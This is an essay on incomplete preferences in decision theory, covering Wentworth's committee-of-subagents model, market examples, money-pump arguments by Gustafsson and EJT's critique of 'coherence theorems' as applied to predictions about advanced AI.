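Wentworth expects such agents in practice because of path dependence. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from DC, but prefers Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we draw one point for each city, the arrows between New York and Boston look like a cycle, but only because the drawing leaves out where the traveller came from.

The solution is to split a state whenever the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there. New York becomes New York (from DC) and New York (from Philadelphia). We should split Boston as well, because otherwise the traveller would prefer New York (from DC) to Boston, and Boston to New York (from Philadelphia), and transitivity would rank New York (from DC) above New York (from Philadelphia). After both splits, the traveller prefers New York (from DC) to Boston (from DC), and Boston (from Philadelphia)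 to New York (from Philadelphia), so these preferences no longer form a cycle.

Wentworth says that the traveller cannot have a preference between being in New York after coming from DC and being there after coming from Philadelphia. He understands a preference as a readiness to move from one state to another, and someone already in New York cannot change where they came from. So path-dependent preferences become incomplete once we include the hidden state, and we can then use the argument about completions to describe the agent as a committee.

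But it is an odd committee. Two rankings are enough, and from worst to best they are:

- Boston (from DC), New York (from DC), New York (from Philadelphia), Boston (from Philadelphia)
- New York (from Philadelphia), Boston (from Philadelphia), Boston (from DC), New York (from DC)

The two members agree about every choice the traveller can face. They disagree only about which city it is better to have come from, so neither ever needs to use a veto. A single utility function would work just as well, such as one that assigns 1 to New York (from DC) and Boston (from Philadelphia), and 0 to the other two states. This function fills in the missing preferences, but none of the traveller's choices would reveal them.

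The same trick works on the pizza agent if we give it extra utility for having the same pizza now as a moment ago. So path dependence doesn't by itself show that an agent needs more than one utility function. Wentworth's view is more convincing when a change between hidden states is physically possible and some part of the system would block it.

### A market with two traders

Wentworth's main example is a market. Suppose two traders spend all their wealth on apples and oranges. The first always spends 75% on apples and the second always spends 25%. Apples cost 1 each. If each trader has 100, they buy 75 and 25 apples, or 100 in total. If the first has 150 and the second has 50, they buy 112.5 and 12.5, or 125 in total. Combined wealth is 200 and the price is the same in both cases, so price and total wealth don't determine how many apples the market buys.

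The traders could get from one case to the other by betting. Say they start with 100 each, disagree about tomorrow's weather, and bet 50 on it. The market then buys 125 apples if the first trader wins and 75 if the second does. Its choice depends on its history through the distribution of wealth, which is the hidden state.

People could change this hidden state, unlike the traveller's past, by moving 50 from the second trader to the first. But the second would refuse the transfer, and the first would refuse to reverse it. If an outsider offered the second trader 1 to agree, the second would still refuse, because they would lose 49. So the market has a gap between the two distributions that passes the small-improvement test in both directions. The traders don't need to meet or vote, because each has a veto over their own goods.

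*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* has a similar example in which a market accepts or rejects an outside offer depending on who is rich. To illustrate this with our two traders, suppose each trader's utility is the average of the logarithms of their apples and oranges, weighted by the proportions they spend on each. If the first trader owns practically everything, a price of one orange per apple means the market has 150 apples and 50 oranges. Someone offers 90 oranges for 40 apples. The trade would raise the first trader's utility from 4.74 to 4.76, so the market accepts. If the second trader owns practically everything instead, the same price means the market has 50 apples and 150 oranges. The same trade would lower the second trader's utility from 4.74 to 4.69, so the market refuses.

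The other speaker in the dialogue replies that this is the wrong set of outcomes because it leaves out who owns what, and that this omission makes the market appear to have hidden state. The preferences of a market made up of Alice and Bob need not depend only on total quantities. The market can value Alice's gaining some peppers differently from Bob's gaining them.

The speaker representing Wentworth accepts this, but says that gaps remain in the market's preferences even if we include who owns what. For example, Alice would veto a trade in which she loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and Bob would veto one in which he loses two mushrooms and Alice gains three peppers. The order dimension of the market's preferences is therefore greater than 1. I think this reply is right as a description of the market, but the two trades together would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob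 no worse off, which makes the refusals look like a mistake.

### What economists mean by a representative agent

Wentworth says economists call this phenomenon the nonexistence of a representative agent. A representative agent is an imaginary consumer who buys whatever the whole population buys. In the textbook definition, which comes from W. M. Gorman, this consumer's preferences can't depend on how income is distributed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) say in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* that such a consumer almost never exists. One exception is a population in which everyone has the same preferences and the share of income they spend on each good doesn't depend on how rich they are.

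In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Yariv and Jackson require the representative's preferences to have the same structure as those of the people represented. They find that such a representative exists only if people's utility is linear in what they receive, which rules out many of the utility functions economists normally use, including logarithmic ones.

But a market often does have a utility function for as long as the distribution of income stays fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev study populations in which each person's spending proportions don't depend on their income, though different people can have different tastes. For any given division of income, there is a single consumer with complete preferences who buys what the population buys at every price. For our traders, this consumer's spending on apples is the average of the two traders' proportions, weighted by their shares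 of income:

- With 100 each: 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%, or 100 apples.
- With 150 and 50: 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%, or 125 apples.

So at any moment the market behaves like an ordinary consumer, but after wealth changes hands it behaves like a different one. Similarly, we can describe the pizza agent as always having a complete ranking, which reverses when it gets a new pizza.

A representative consumer may also be a bad guide to what is good for the people it represents. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative, whose preferences explain what the population buys, from a normative one, whose preferences also reflect the population's average welfare. A positive representative exists under much weaker conditions than Gorman's. A market could therefore buy things as a single agent would, even if its purchases serve no one's interests.

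None of these results shows that a market has no utility function of any kind. The results of Gorman and of Yariv and Jackson rule out representatives of particular forms, and someone could still look for a function over complete lists of who owns what. The example with two traders is better evidence for Wentworth's view than the general results, because we can see which trader blocks which change.

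### Committees that face lotteries

Wentworth's argument about committees applies only when the agent knows what it will get. He conjectured, but did not prove, that under uncertainty a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers can represent any path-dependent system that nobody can exploit.

Economists had already proved part of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", though they didn't develop it, and Aumann wrote that he couldn't see how to make it work. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked it out for lotteries. They show that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

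p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here E_p[u] is the average of u over the prizes in p. We can think of each u as a member of a committee that ranks p at least as high as q if every member does.

The axioms are those of ordinary expected utility theory without completeness. Preferences must satisfy transitivity and independence, as in Bewley's theory, and every lottery must be ranked at least as high as itself. Continuity requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the sequences' limits. The set of prizes must also be compact, as is any finite set or any range of sums of money with a minimum and a maximum.

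With lotteries, the committee's choices depend on how strongly each member prefers one pizza to another, as well as on how they rank them. Suppose the pepperoni lover assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to both, and the mushroom lover assigns the same numbers with mushroom and pepperoni swapped. An equal chance of cheese or both toppings is worth 1.5 to each of them. A mushroom pizza is worth 1 to the pepperoni lover and 2 to the mushroom lover, so they disagree, and the committee has a gap between the lottery and the mushroom pizza. If both members instead assign 10 to the pizza with both toppings, the lottery is worth 5 to each, and they give up the mushroom pizza for it. The committee acts the same with either set of numbers when all the pizzas are certain, because each member's ranking is unchanged.

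The theorem doesn't identify a unique committee. Adding a third member whose utility is the average of the other two doesn't change the committee's preferences, because that member never objects to something the others both accept. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when we can get the same functions from both by mixing, rescaling, adding constants and taking limits.

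This settles only part of what Wentworth left open. The theorem assumes independence and continuity, whereas he wanted to derive a committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. It also takes the probabilities as given, so the members can disagree only about what is good. Bewley's theorem covers the opposite case, in which the members share a utility function but have different probabilities. Our two traders differ in both ways, since they like different fruit and disagree about the weather. Both theorems describe preferences at a single time, so they don't cover hidden state that changes as the agent trades. They also don't require an agent with a gap in its preferences to keep what it has. Bewley had to assume that separately.

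### Whether splitting makes everything consistent

Splitting states might seem to let us make any behaviour look consistent. No history happens twice, so if we treat every history as a different state, nobody has cyclic preferences. We could say that the job candidate who paid the dean $60 didn't return to where he began, because he now has a full professorship after three exchanges instead of after none.

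Wentworth's procedure splits a state only if the agent's later preferences depend on how the agent reached that state. The candidate would make the same three exchanges again tomorrow, so we have no reason to split his state, and his preferences still form a cycle.

Wentworth also says that the external variables are the things the system can choose between, or that someone could offer it in a trade. He denies that the line between internal and external variables is arbitrary or depends on what we can observe. The distribution of wealth in a market could be public knowledge and still be internal, because the market cannot choose it. No one can trade the radius of the moon today, but if it became possible to change it, a market could make choices about it.

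This restricts behaviour, but it still allows some agents that lose money. Suppose the candidate notices after the third exchange that he is back where he started, and refuses to trade any more. Wentworth says that an agent with this sort of cycle detector has no true cycle, because the state of the detector has changed, but the candidate is still $60 poorer. The number of such trades an agent can make is limited if its hidden state can take only finitely many values, but otherwise it may be unlimited. For example, a candidate might need one more day of rest after each lap than after the previous one. His later choices differ after every lap, so he never returns to the same full state, but the dean can charge him on every lap forever.

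Another difficult case is an agent that has no initial preference between toppings but, once it has a topping, prefers any it hasn't tried. It never cycles, because every swap is for something new. To represent it with a committee, we need a separate state for each combination of its current topping and the toppings it has tried. That means 12 states for three toppings and 5,120 for ten.

Wentworth agrees that the committee exists, but thinks it is the wrong model. He finds it more natural to say that the agent is uncertain about the toppings and learns about each one by trying it, so its hidden state is information. This seems right to me, but it makes path dependence weak evidence of internal parties, because a single agent that learns can be path-dependent too.

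### Unanimity or subagents

Critics have pointed out that the requirement of unanimity seems to do most of the work in Wentworth's argument, and the subagents very little. Suppose three people have the following rankings, from best to worst:

- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple

If each member of the group can veto a swap, the group keeps whatever pizza it has. If the members vote by majority, the group swaps pineapple for onion, mushroom for pineapple and onion for mushroom, the same cycle that costs Yudkowsky's pizza agent its penny. Each member's utility function is the same in both cases.

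If instead the mushroom lover can sabotage a pizza that has only pepperoni, but the pepperoni lover can't retaliate, the pair goes from pepperoni to cheese, from cheese to mushroom, and from mushroom to both. This gives a complete ranking, but it puts plain cheese above pepperoni, which neither of them would do. A person might similarly go from working to burning out, and then to spending time with friends.

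Wentworth agrees that a system's behavior depends mostly on how its subagents interact. He adds that a system can act like a unanimous committee without looking like one. In a market, each person can veto trades that affect their own goods and doesn't care what happens to anyone else's. He thinks the human mind may be similar, with different parts able to block decisions that directly affect what they care about. This might explain why people are so reluctant to trade one sacred value against another.

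The theorems show that a committee of subagents could produce the behaviour, but they leave open whether the subagents exist. A gap could also come from a lack of information or a limit on computation. Bewley's agent, for example, is a single person with several probabilities in mind. This matters because real parties can make deals with each other, and the possibility of such deals changed Wentworth's mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, but it isn't clear what it would mean for two probabilities in one person's head to make a deal.

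Wentworth's original reply was that evolution would favour real subagents. Most small changes to an organism built from subagents with vetoes produce a different set of subagents, which still avoids wasteful cycles, whereas most small changes to an organism that merely happens to behave as though it had subagents would end that behaviour. He therefore conjectured that this behaviour rarely evolves without the corresponding structure. The argument depends on mutations preserving the vetoes, because a mutation that replaced a veto with a majority vote could produce cycles even in an organism made entirely of subagents.

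### How many subagents it takes

Wentworth's model is less useful if it needs an enormous number of subagents. An agent might prefer one pizza to another if the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more, and have a gap otherwise. With k toppings there are 2^k possible pizzas. A committee with one member per topping represents the agent's preferences, so 20 subagents are enough for the more than a million pizzas that 20 toppings allow.

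We need a separate member for each topping. The agent has a gap between mushroom alone and every topping except mushroom, so some member must prefer mushroom alone. Likewise, some member must prefer pepperoni alone to every topping except pepperoni. Suppose the same member did both. They would prefer mushroom alone to everything but mushroom, which includes pepperoni and so is at least as good for them as pepperoni alone. They would also prefer pepperoni alone to everything but pepperoni, which includes mushroom and so is at least as good for them as mushroom alone. They would then prefer mushroom alone to itself, which is impossible.

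This case is favourable because the number of subagents grows only with the logarithm of the number of pizzas. If the menu contains only the pizzas with one topping and those with all but one, it has just 2k pizzas, but the agent still needs k subagents.

For randomly generated preferences, the number of subagents needed depends on how often the agent has a preference. Suppose we put 2^k states in a fixed order and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to draw an arrow from the earlier state to the later one. When k is large, the order dimension is almost certainly between about √k and √(4k/3). If each atom counts as one yes-or-no fact, an object with 10^28 atoms, about as many as a human body, would need around 10^14 subagents. That's fewer than the number of atoms, but far too many for a useful model of a mind.

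Human preferences aren't random, however. People seem to care about a fairly small number of things, which tend to be the things they use to describe and predict the world. Someone who cares about saving lives and preserving beauty, and won't trade one for the other, could have gaps between infinitely many pairs of outcomes and still need only two subagents. So whether the model is practical depends on how many separate values produce the gaps, rather than on the number of gaps. Nobody has measured how many such values people have.

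### When the system holds neither option

Suppose the committee has a cheese pizza and someone offers to exchange it for either mushroom or pepperoni. Both members approve of both exchanges, so unanimity doesn't determine which one they make. A critic asked Wentworth what his agent does here, and how close the agent has to get to the mushroom pizza before it counts as having it.

Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the answer, which depends on details of the system's internal structure that the preferences leave out. He compared this to offering a market $5,000 for five shares of Apple. The shares could come from any of the traders who own some, and there are many ways to divide the money that leave everybody at least as well off. Economists call the range of possible outcomes the contract curve. They usually add assumptions to narrow it down, such as the law of one price,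 under which identical goods sell for the same price throughout the market. In a real market, the outcome also depends on details such as who is trading that day.

He also expects most undetermined choices in real systems to be between hidden states. The person buying the Apple shares gets the same five shares whoever sells them, and the difference shows up only later, when the market responds to another offer.

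This is a good answer for markets, but it doesn't help much with the pizza, where everyone can see which topping the committee chose. The simplest way to complete the model is to let the committee accept the first proposal that nobody vetoes. If the mushroom lover speaks first, the committee gets mushroom, and the mushroom lover then vetoes any swap for pepperoni. If the pepperoni lover had spoken first, the same two people with the same utility functions would have kept pepperoni.

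## The view that preferences should be complete because gaps are costly

The status quo rule and the committee's vetoes both stop an agent from ending up with something worse than it had. They don't help when the only way to something better goes through an option the agent has no reason to prefer. So an agent with gaps seems to face a dilemma. If it trades freely across a gap, it can lose money, but if it refuses, it can miss out on money that an agent with complete preferences would collect.

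*Money-Pump Arguments* makes the most thorough case that gaps are irrational, and it relies on a distinction between two kinds of money pump. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. The dean's scheme became forcing once he asked for his fee first, because the candidate's cyclic preferences then left the candidate with no better option than to pay. The simplest pumps for an agent with gaps are non-forcing, and Gustafsson mainly tries to turn one of them into a forcing pump.

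### The souring tree and the sweetening tree

A is the mushroom pizza and B is the pepperoni pizza. A− is A minus a penny, and A+ is A plus a penny. The agent prefers A+ to A, and A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of A+, A and A−.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring tree in 1997. In this tree, the agent holds A and someone offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the same person offers to swap B for A−. The sweetening tree is the same except that the second offer is A+. In both trees, the agent knows about the second offer before it answers the first.

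| Tree | Second offer | Maximality, applied at each step | Status quo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | A− | may end with A, B or A− | keeps A |
| Sweetening | A+ | may end with A, B or A+ | keeps A |

As before, the status quo rule prevents the loss that maximality allows in the souring tree. But in the sweetening tree it leaves the agent with A, when two free swaps would have given it the same pizza and a penny. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), raises this as the drawback of Wentworth's rule. (EJT is the philosopher Elliott Thornley.)

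The ticket agent can turn down a sure gain, which looks odd. It has 50 in cash, and its probabilities for the event run from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone offers it a ticket for 50 and promises to buy the ticket back for 55 before anyone learns whether the event occurred. Buying and reselling the ticket would earn the agent 5 without risk, but it declines. An agent with a single probability always buys the ticket, then sells it back if it values the ticket below 55 and keeps it if it values the ticket above 55.

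Foresight doesn't help if the agent applies the status quo rule afresh at each step. The agent can see that it could buy the ticket and then sell it for 55, but it correctly predicts that it would refuse the 55. Once it owned the ticket, the ticket would be its status quo, and it sells a ticket only for more than 60. Buying the ticket therefore means swapping 50 for a ticket it will keep, and the agent doesn't prefer the ticket to 50.

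If the second offer were 61, the agent would buy, knowing that it would then sell. So the most it can miss in one such tree is 20, the width of the gap, when it starts with 40 and the second offer is 60. But the same opportunity can come up again.

Mandler defended the status quo rule on the grounds that the agent never hands over money for nothing, and that is still true here. Gustafsson also does not treat a missed gain as a sign of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay something extra. Someone who prefers more money to less has to stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, they could have had more. So if missing a sure gain were irrational, preferring more money to less would be irrational too.

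This is a good reason not to condemn every missed gain, but it doesn't excuse the ticket agent. The endless series has no best place to stop, whereas the ticket agent could have had 55 by making two trades it knew about. The missed gain in the sweetening tree seems to be a real drawback of the status quo rule, even if it isn't exploitation.

### From a permitted loss to a forced one

Gustafsson's own argument starts from the souring tree. An agent that follows maximality might end with A−, but it might also stop at B, and then the exploiter has only swapped one pizza for another. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the tree a poor way to exploit anyone, but he asks where the agent went wrong if it does end with A−.

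Gustafsson takes it to be irrational for an agent that knows the whole decision tree to turn down A and then choose A−. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, he argues, at least one of the two choices must be irrational, because the agent could never use a requirement to avoid the loss if no single choice could violate it. The second choice can't be irrational, because by then A is gone whatever the agent does, and it has no preference between the remaining options, B and A−. So giving up A must have been the mistake. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so giving up A was irrational even if the agent goes on to stop at B.

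This gives him a principle of precaution, which is that an agent shouldn't give up X if doing so leads to a choice between X− and something the agent doesn't prefer to X−.

An agent that takes this precaution keeps A in the souring tree, so it is safe there. But an exploiter can use the agent's caution against it. Gustafsson's forcing pump consists of four offers, made one at a time to an agent that holds a mushroom pizza. The offers stop as soon as the agent accepts one:

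1. a mushroom pizza minus a penny
2. a mushroom pizza minus two pennies
3. a pepperoni pizza
4. a pepperoni pizza minus a penny

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps its mushroom pizza for free. We can find what a cautious agent does by working backwards. It might accept the fourth offer, pepperoni minus a penny, because it has a gap between the two pizzas. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with pepperoni minus a penny, so it would accept the third offer and get pepperoni. This makes the second offer a choice between mushroom minus two pennies and pepperoni, and because of the gap it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with mushroom minus two pennies, so it accepts the first offer and pays a penny for the pizza it already had.

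An exploiter could extend the series backwards by first demanding a large sum and then gradually smaller ones, so that the agent pays a fortune at the start. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that anyone is unlikely to meet such an exploiter. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

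Gustafsson argues that a finite mind can have complete preferences even though it can't store a ranking of every pair of options. On this view, having a preference only means being disposed to rank two options if you compared them. A calculator can similarly work out any sum you ask for without storing every sum.

### What a defender of gaps can deny

Gustafsson makes assumptions about how small changes affect gaps. He also assumes that the four offers are possible and that the agent predicts its own later choices as long as it hasn't yet done anything irrational. Most of the controversy is about the remaining principles.

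| Principle | Claim | What a defender of gaps can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree separability | Only what the agent can still reach affects which choices are rational | Its plan, or what it has turned down, can also matter |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to turn down X and then choose X− in a tree you know | Usually accepted |
| Rational decomposition | An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, if beliefs and preferences are in order | The fault can lie in the series as a whole |
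| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later | Taking B is fine if the agent then stops |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could keep for free | Usually accepted |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they force an irrational choice in any possible situation | Reasonable preferences can meet with bad luck |

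Critics of the argument usually dispute separability. Gustafsson admits that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans unless they preferred to depart from them, but he sees nothing irrational in departing without such a preference.

Wlodek Rabinowicz argues against rational decomposition with an example that fits our pizza committee. Suppose a swap is acceptable as long as one member supports it. The pepperoni lover supports swapping A for B, and the mushroom lover supports swapping B for A−. Each swap is acceptable, but together they replace A with A−, which both members think is worse. Rabinowicz concludes that the series is irrational although neither choice is. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the series wouldn't guide the agent away from it at any particular moment. Gustafsson seems to assume that guidance must forbid a single choice,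 but a committee could also agree in advance not to make both swaps.

Gustafsson once rejected future-choice independence himself. In 2016 he suggested that giving up A for B is irrational if the agent later chooses A−, but permissible if it keeps B. He now thinks it implausible that the rationality of a choice depends on later events. His later view is more natural for an agent that can't predict its own choices.

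An agent that knows it follows the status quo rule gets through all four offers without paying. It would refuse the fourth, because it doesn't prefer pepperoni minus a penny to mushroom. Foreseeing this, it treats the third offer as a choice between pepperoni and mushroom, and refuses that too, so it has no reason to pay even one penny. Gustafsson considers agents who are certain how they will choose between options separated by a preference gap. He says the certainty makes no difference, because it still wouldn't be irrational for them to choose the other way.

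Bewley can't easily object to this, since he accepts that rationality doesn't require inertia. Someone who thinks rationality requires the status quo rule has a better answer. If an agent refuses pepperoni and then accepts pepperoni minus a penny, this person can say the agent's mistake was accepting the second pizza, so the derivation of precaution fails. But they then have to explain why it is irrational to swap one pizza for another when you prefer neither, which is a stronger claim than Bewley made. They also have to accept the result in the sweetening tree.

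Precaution is open to doubt even without the status quo rule. A commenter on EJT's post pointed out that precaution treats a gap like a tie. If you are exactly indifferent between an apple and a banana, a small risk of getting a worse banana is a good reason to take the better banana now. But if you can't compare apples with bananas, it isn't clear why such a small risk should determine your choice.

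We can check this with the committee whose members each value their favourite single topping at 2 and the other at 1. Let a penny be worth 0.01 to both members, and let q be the probability that the committee would accept the fourth offer if it refused the third. Accepting the third offer gives the mushroom lover 1. Refusing it gives them an expected 2(1 − q) + 0.99q, or 2 − 1.01q, which is more than 1 unless q is above about 0.99. The pepperoni lover prefers to accept whatever q is. So the committee has a gap between accepting and refusing for almost every value of q, but under precaution it must accept even if q is one in a million. Gustafsson's derivation doesn't depend on any assumption about what the agent expects to do, so he would apply it here too. That looks like a weakness, because the pump is then forcing only for agents that ignore what they know about themselves.

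### Whether any theorem shows that gaps are costly

Gustafsson presents his conclusion as depending on all of these principles, but writers on AI have often suggested that mathematics alone is enough. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reconstructs their usual starting point as the claim that, whatever you care about, you do best by giving it consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected total. According to the argument, advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because they won't waste what they value, and they may be dangerous as a result.

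Many authors attribute the first step to "coherence theorems", which they say show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated plan unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. EJT checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem doesn't involve losses, and because completeness is one of its conditions, it can't be a reason to accept completeness. Savage's theorem has the same form, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do show how to take money from someone, but only if that person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. They place no condition on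 the person's preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it is about domination. Suppose the world could be in either of two states, and plot each available policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the two states. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximize expected utility for some probabilities, both above zero. To prove this, we draw a straight line through an undominated point that keeps all the available policies on one side, and its slope gives the probabilities. But we can only plot the points if every outcome has a utility. No utility for pepperoni fits the pizza agent's refusals, so we can't plot its policies, and the theorem doesn't apply. As EJT says, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

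EJT traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses. According to EJT, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so thought that an argument against cyclic preferences established a full ranking.

Gustafsson's book doesn't establish the claim, because his conclusion depends on premises that one can reject. His conclusion is also about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction about how advanced systems will behave. His separability principle would support that prediction only if those systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. EJT sees no reason to expect this. An agent could remember those options and never accept anything worse than one of them, which would protect it from losses like the one in the souring tree.

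### The replies

Some of the criticism was about terminology. The commenter habryka objected that the cited results are plainly theorems about coherence in some sense, and that EJT had picked a definition none of them meets. EJT answered that people may use the name however they like, but the specific claim about dominated plans remains unproved. That seems right, and the more interesting replies are attempts to prove the claim.

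Yudkowsky offered a short proof. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent shouldn't object because it has no preference between them. He would then apply the complete class theorem. The first step assumes that an agent that can't compare two goods is willing to swap them. Maximality allows each swap but doesn't require it, so this is the non-forcing money pump again.

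His second reply is stronger. He said that an agent follows a dominated plan when it passes up free money as well as when someone pumps money out of it. An agent using the status quo rule passes up free money in the sweetening tree. A commenter replied that an agent with a gap between an apple and a banana would still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000, so it turns down only small offers, much as a cautious dealer sets a buying price below the selling price. But that reply doesn't apply to the ticket agent, which turns down a certain gain of 5 in the same currency.

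EJT's rule doesn't clearly avoid the problem either. At the first step of the sweetening tree, the agent hasn't yet turned anything down, so the rule, taken literally, allows it to keep A. The agent has to compare whole plans to rule that out. Yudkowsky's point therefore counts against some ways of acting on incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that every way wastes money.

The commenter Lucius argued that decision theory is only about what an agent does, so if its choices fit a utility function, it makes no difference whether its underlying preferences have gaps. EJT replied that an argument about losses can't be only about behaviour. An agent that pays to swap ice cream flavours in a cycle has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of swaps. To predict whether it will stop, we have to say what its preferences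 are about, and then we can also observe whether they have gaps.

Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness. One exchange under the post is about transitivity without completeness. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It can choose A or C, and if it chooses C, it can then pay a penny to swap C for B and another penny to swap B for A. An agent without foresight might end up with A, two pennies poorer, while one with foresight chooses A at the start.

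But if someone charges a penny for choosing A at the start, this agent will pay it, because it expects that choosing C would end in A minus two pennies. Without the later offers, it might choose C for free. So the agent pays to avoid having more options. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, but noted that the agent still doesn't end up with anything it considers worse than what another plan would have given it. He also became less sure that an AI system would know its trades in advance, and thought that without this knowledge, losses might push it towards transitive preferences after all. He mentioned work by the philosopher Adam Bales that supports the other side.

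Another commenter observed that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated plans only if it has foresight, knows which offers are coming and follows a special rule, whereas a utility maximizer needs one more condition on its preferences. On this view, utility maximizers are a simple and natural kind of agent, and a search for powerful systems would probably find something close to one. EJT accepted the first point and thought the second could well be right. But he rejected the further claim that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps would probably become a utility maximizer to avoid losses.

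## The view that gaps are acceptable but choice should be between whole plans

In the sweetening tree, the pizza agent misses a penny because it answers each offer separately. It could instead list everything it might end up with: its mushroom pizza (A), a pepperoni pizza (B), and a mushroom pizza with a penny (A+). It would cross off A, since it prefers A+. It would still have a gap between B and A+, and it could end up with either. People who defend gaps this way think the agent's mistake is judging trades one at a time instead of choosing between whole plans.

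Such an agent needs a rule for choosing between plans when its preferences have gaps, and a rule for sticking to the chosen plan as offers arrive.

### Choosing from a list that contains gaps

Utility maximizers use optimality, the rule that an agent may choose an option if it ranks that option at least as high as every other. The pizza agent ranks neither A+ nor B at least as high as the other, so optimality permits nothing. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, objects that an agent that can't compare two options should normally be free to take either. Maximality allows this. It permits both A+ and B, because the agent prefers nothing on the list to either, and it excludes A.

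Bradley thinks maximality permits too much when preferences aren't transitive. He gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher considers one student better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann and Carol are level in both, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol, but Bradley sees nothing irrational in leaving them unranked.

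If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality permits her to give it to Ann or Carol. It rules out Bob because she ranks Ann above him, yet she ranks Carol equal to Bob. Bradley therefore proposes strong maximality. The agent first excludes every option that it ranks strictly below another. It then excludes any option that it ranks equal to an excluded one, and repeats this step until there are no more to exclude. The teacher excludes Bob, then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann.

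The example would be more convincing if the labels were swapped. A gap usually arises when two students are each better at a different subject, whereas being level in both subjects looks like a tie. With the labels swapped, transitivity still fails, but strong maximality permits both Ann and Carol, just as maximality does.

Strong maximality can also exclude every option. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, choosing between one, two and three lumps of sugar, excludes one lump because she prefers three, then two because she ranks two equal to one, and then three because she ranks three equal to two. Bradley proves that with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves at least one exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. It is weaker than transitivity but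 stronger than acyclicity, and Suzumura showed that preferences have a completion exactly when they satisfy it. The teacher's preferences have a completion, since she could rank Ann first with Bob and Carol tied below her, but the coffee drinker's do not.

If we insist that the pizza agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, its preferences have the same pattern as the coffee drinker's, and strong maximality rules out every pizza. If we describe the agent as having gaps, it can choose A+ or B. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, similarly conclude that small-improvement cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the agent's ranking is complete.

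The two rules permit the same choices when preferences are transitive. If an agent prefers X to Y and ranks Y equal to Z, then it also prefers X to Z, so maximality already excludes everything that strong maximality does. The pizza agent's preferences are transitive, so we can use maximality for it.

### Whether the order of comparison matters

A gap might seem to make an agent's choices depend on the order in which it compares its options. Charles Plott's condition of path independence, from 1973, lets us check. Let C(X) be the set of options that a rule permits from a menu X. Plott's condition is that for all menus X and Y,

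C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ C(Y)).

In other words, if we split a menu into two parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the options chosen, we get the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once.

Maximality satisfies this condition whenever there are finitely many options and strict preference is transitive and has no cycles. Suppose first that maximality permits x from the whole menu. Then the agent prefers nothing on the menu to x, so x wins its heat. The other finalists also come from the menu, so x wins the final too.

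Now suppose x wins the final, but the agent prefers some y on the menu to x. If y didn't win its heat, the agent prefers something else in that heat to y. If that option didn't win either, the agent prefers another one to it, and so on. The heat is finite and there are no cycles, so we eventually reach a winner, z. By transitivity, the agent prefers z to x. But z is in the final, so x can't have won it.

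If we put A and B in one heat and A+ in the other, all three pizzas reach the final, and A+ and B win. If A and A+ share a heat instead, A is eliminated in that heat, but A+ and B still win the final. So a gap doesn't by itself make choice path-dependent.

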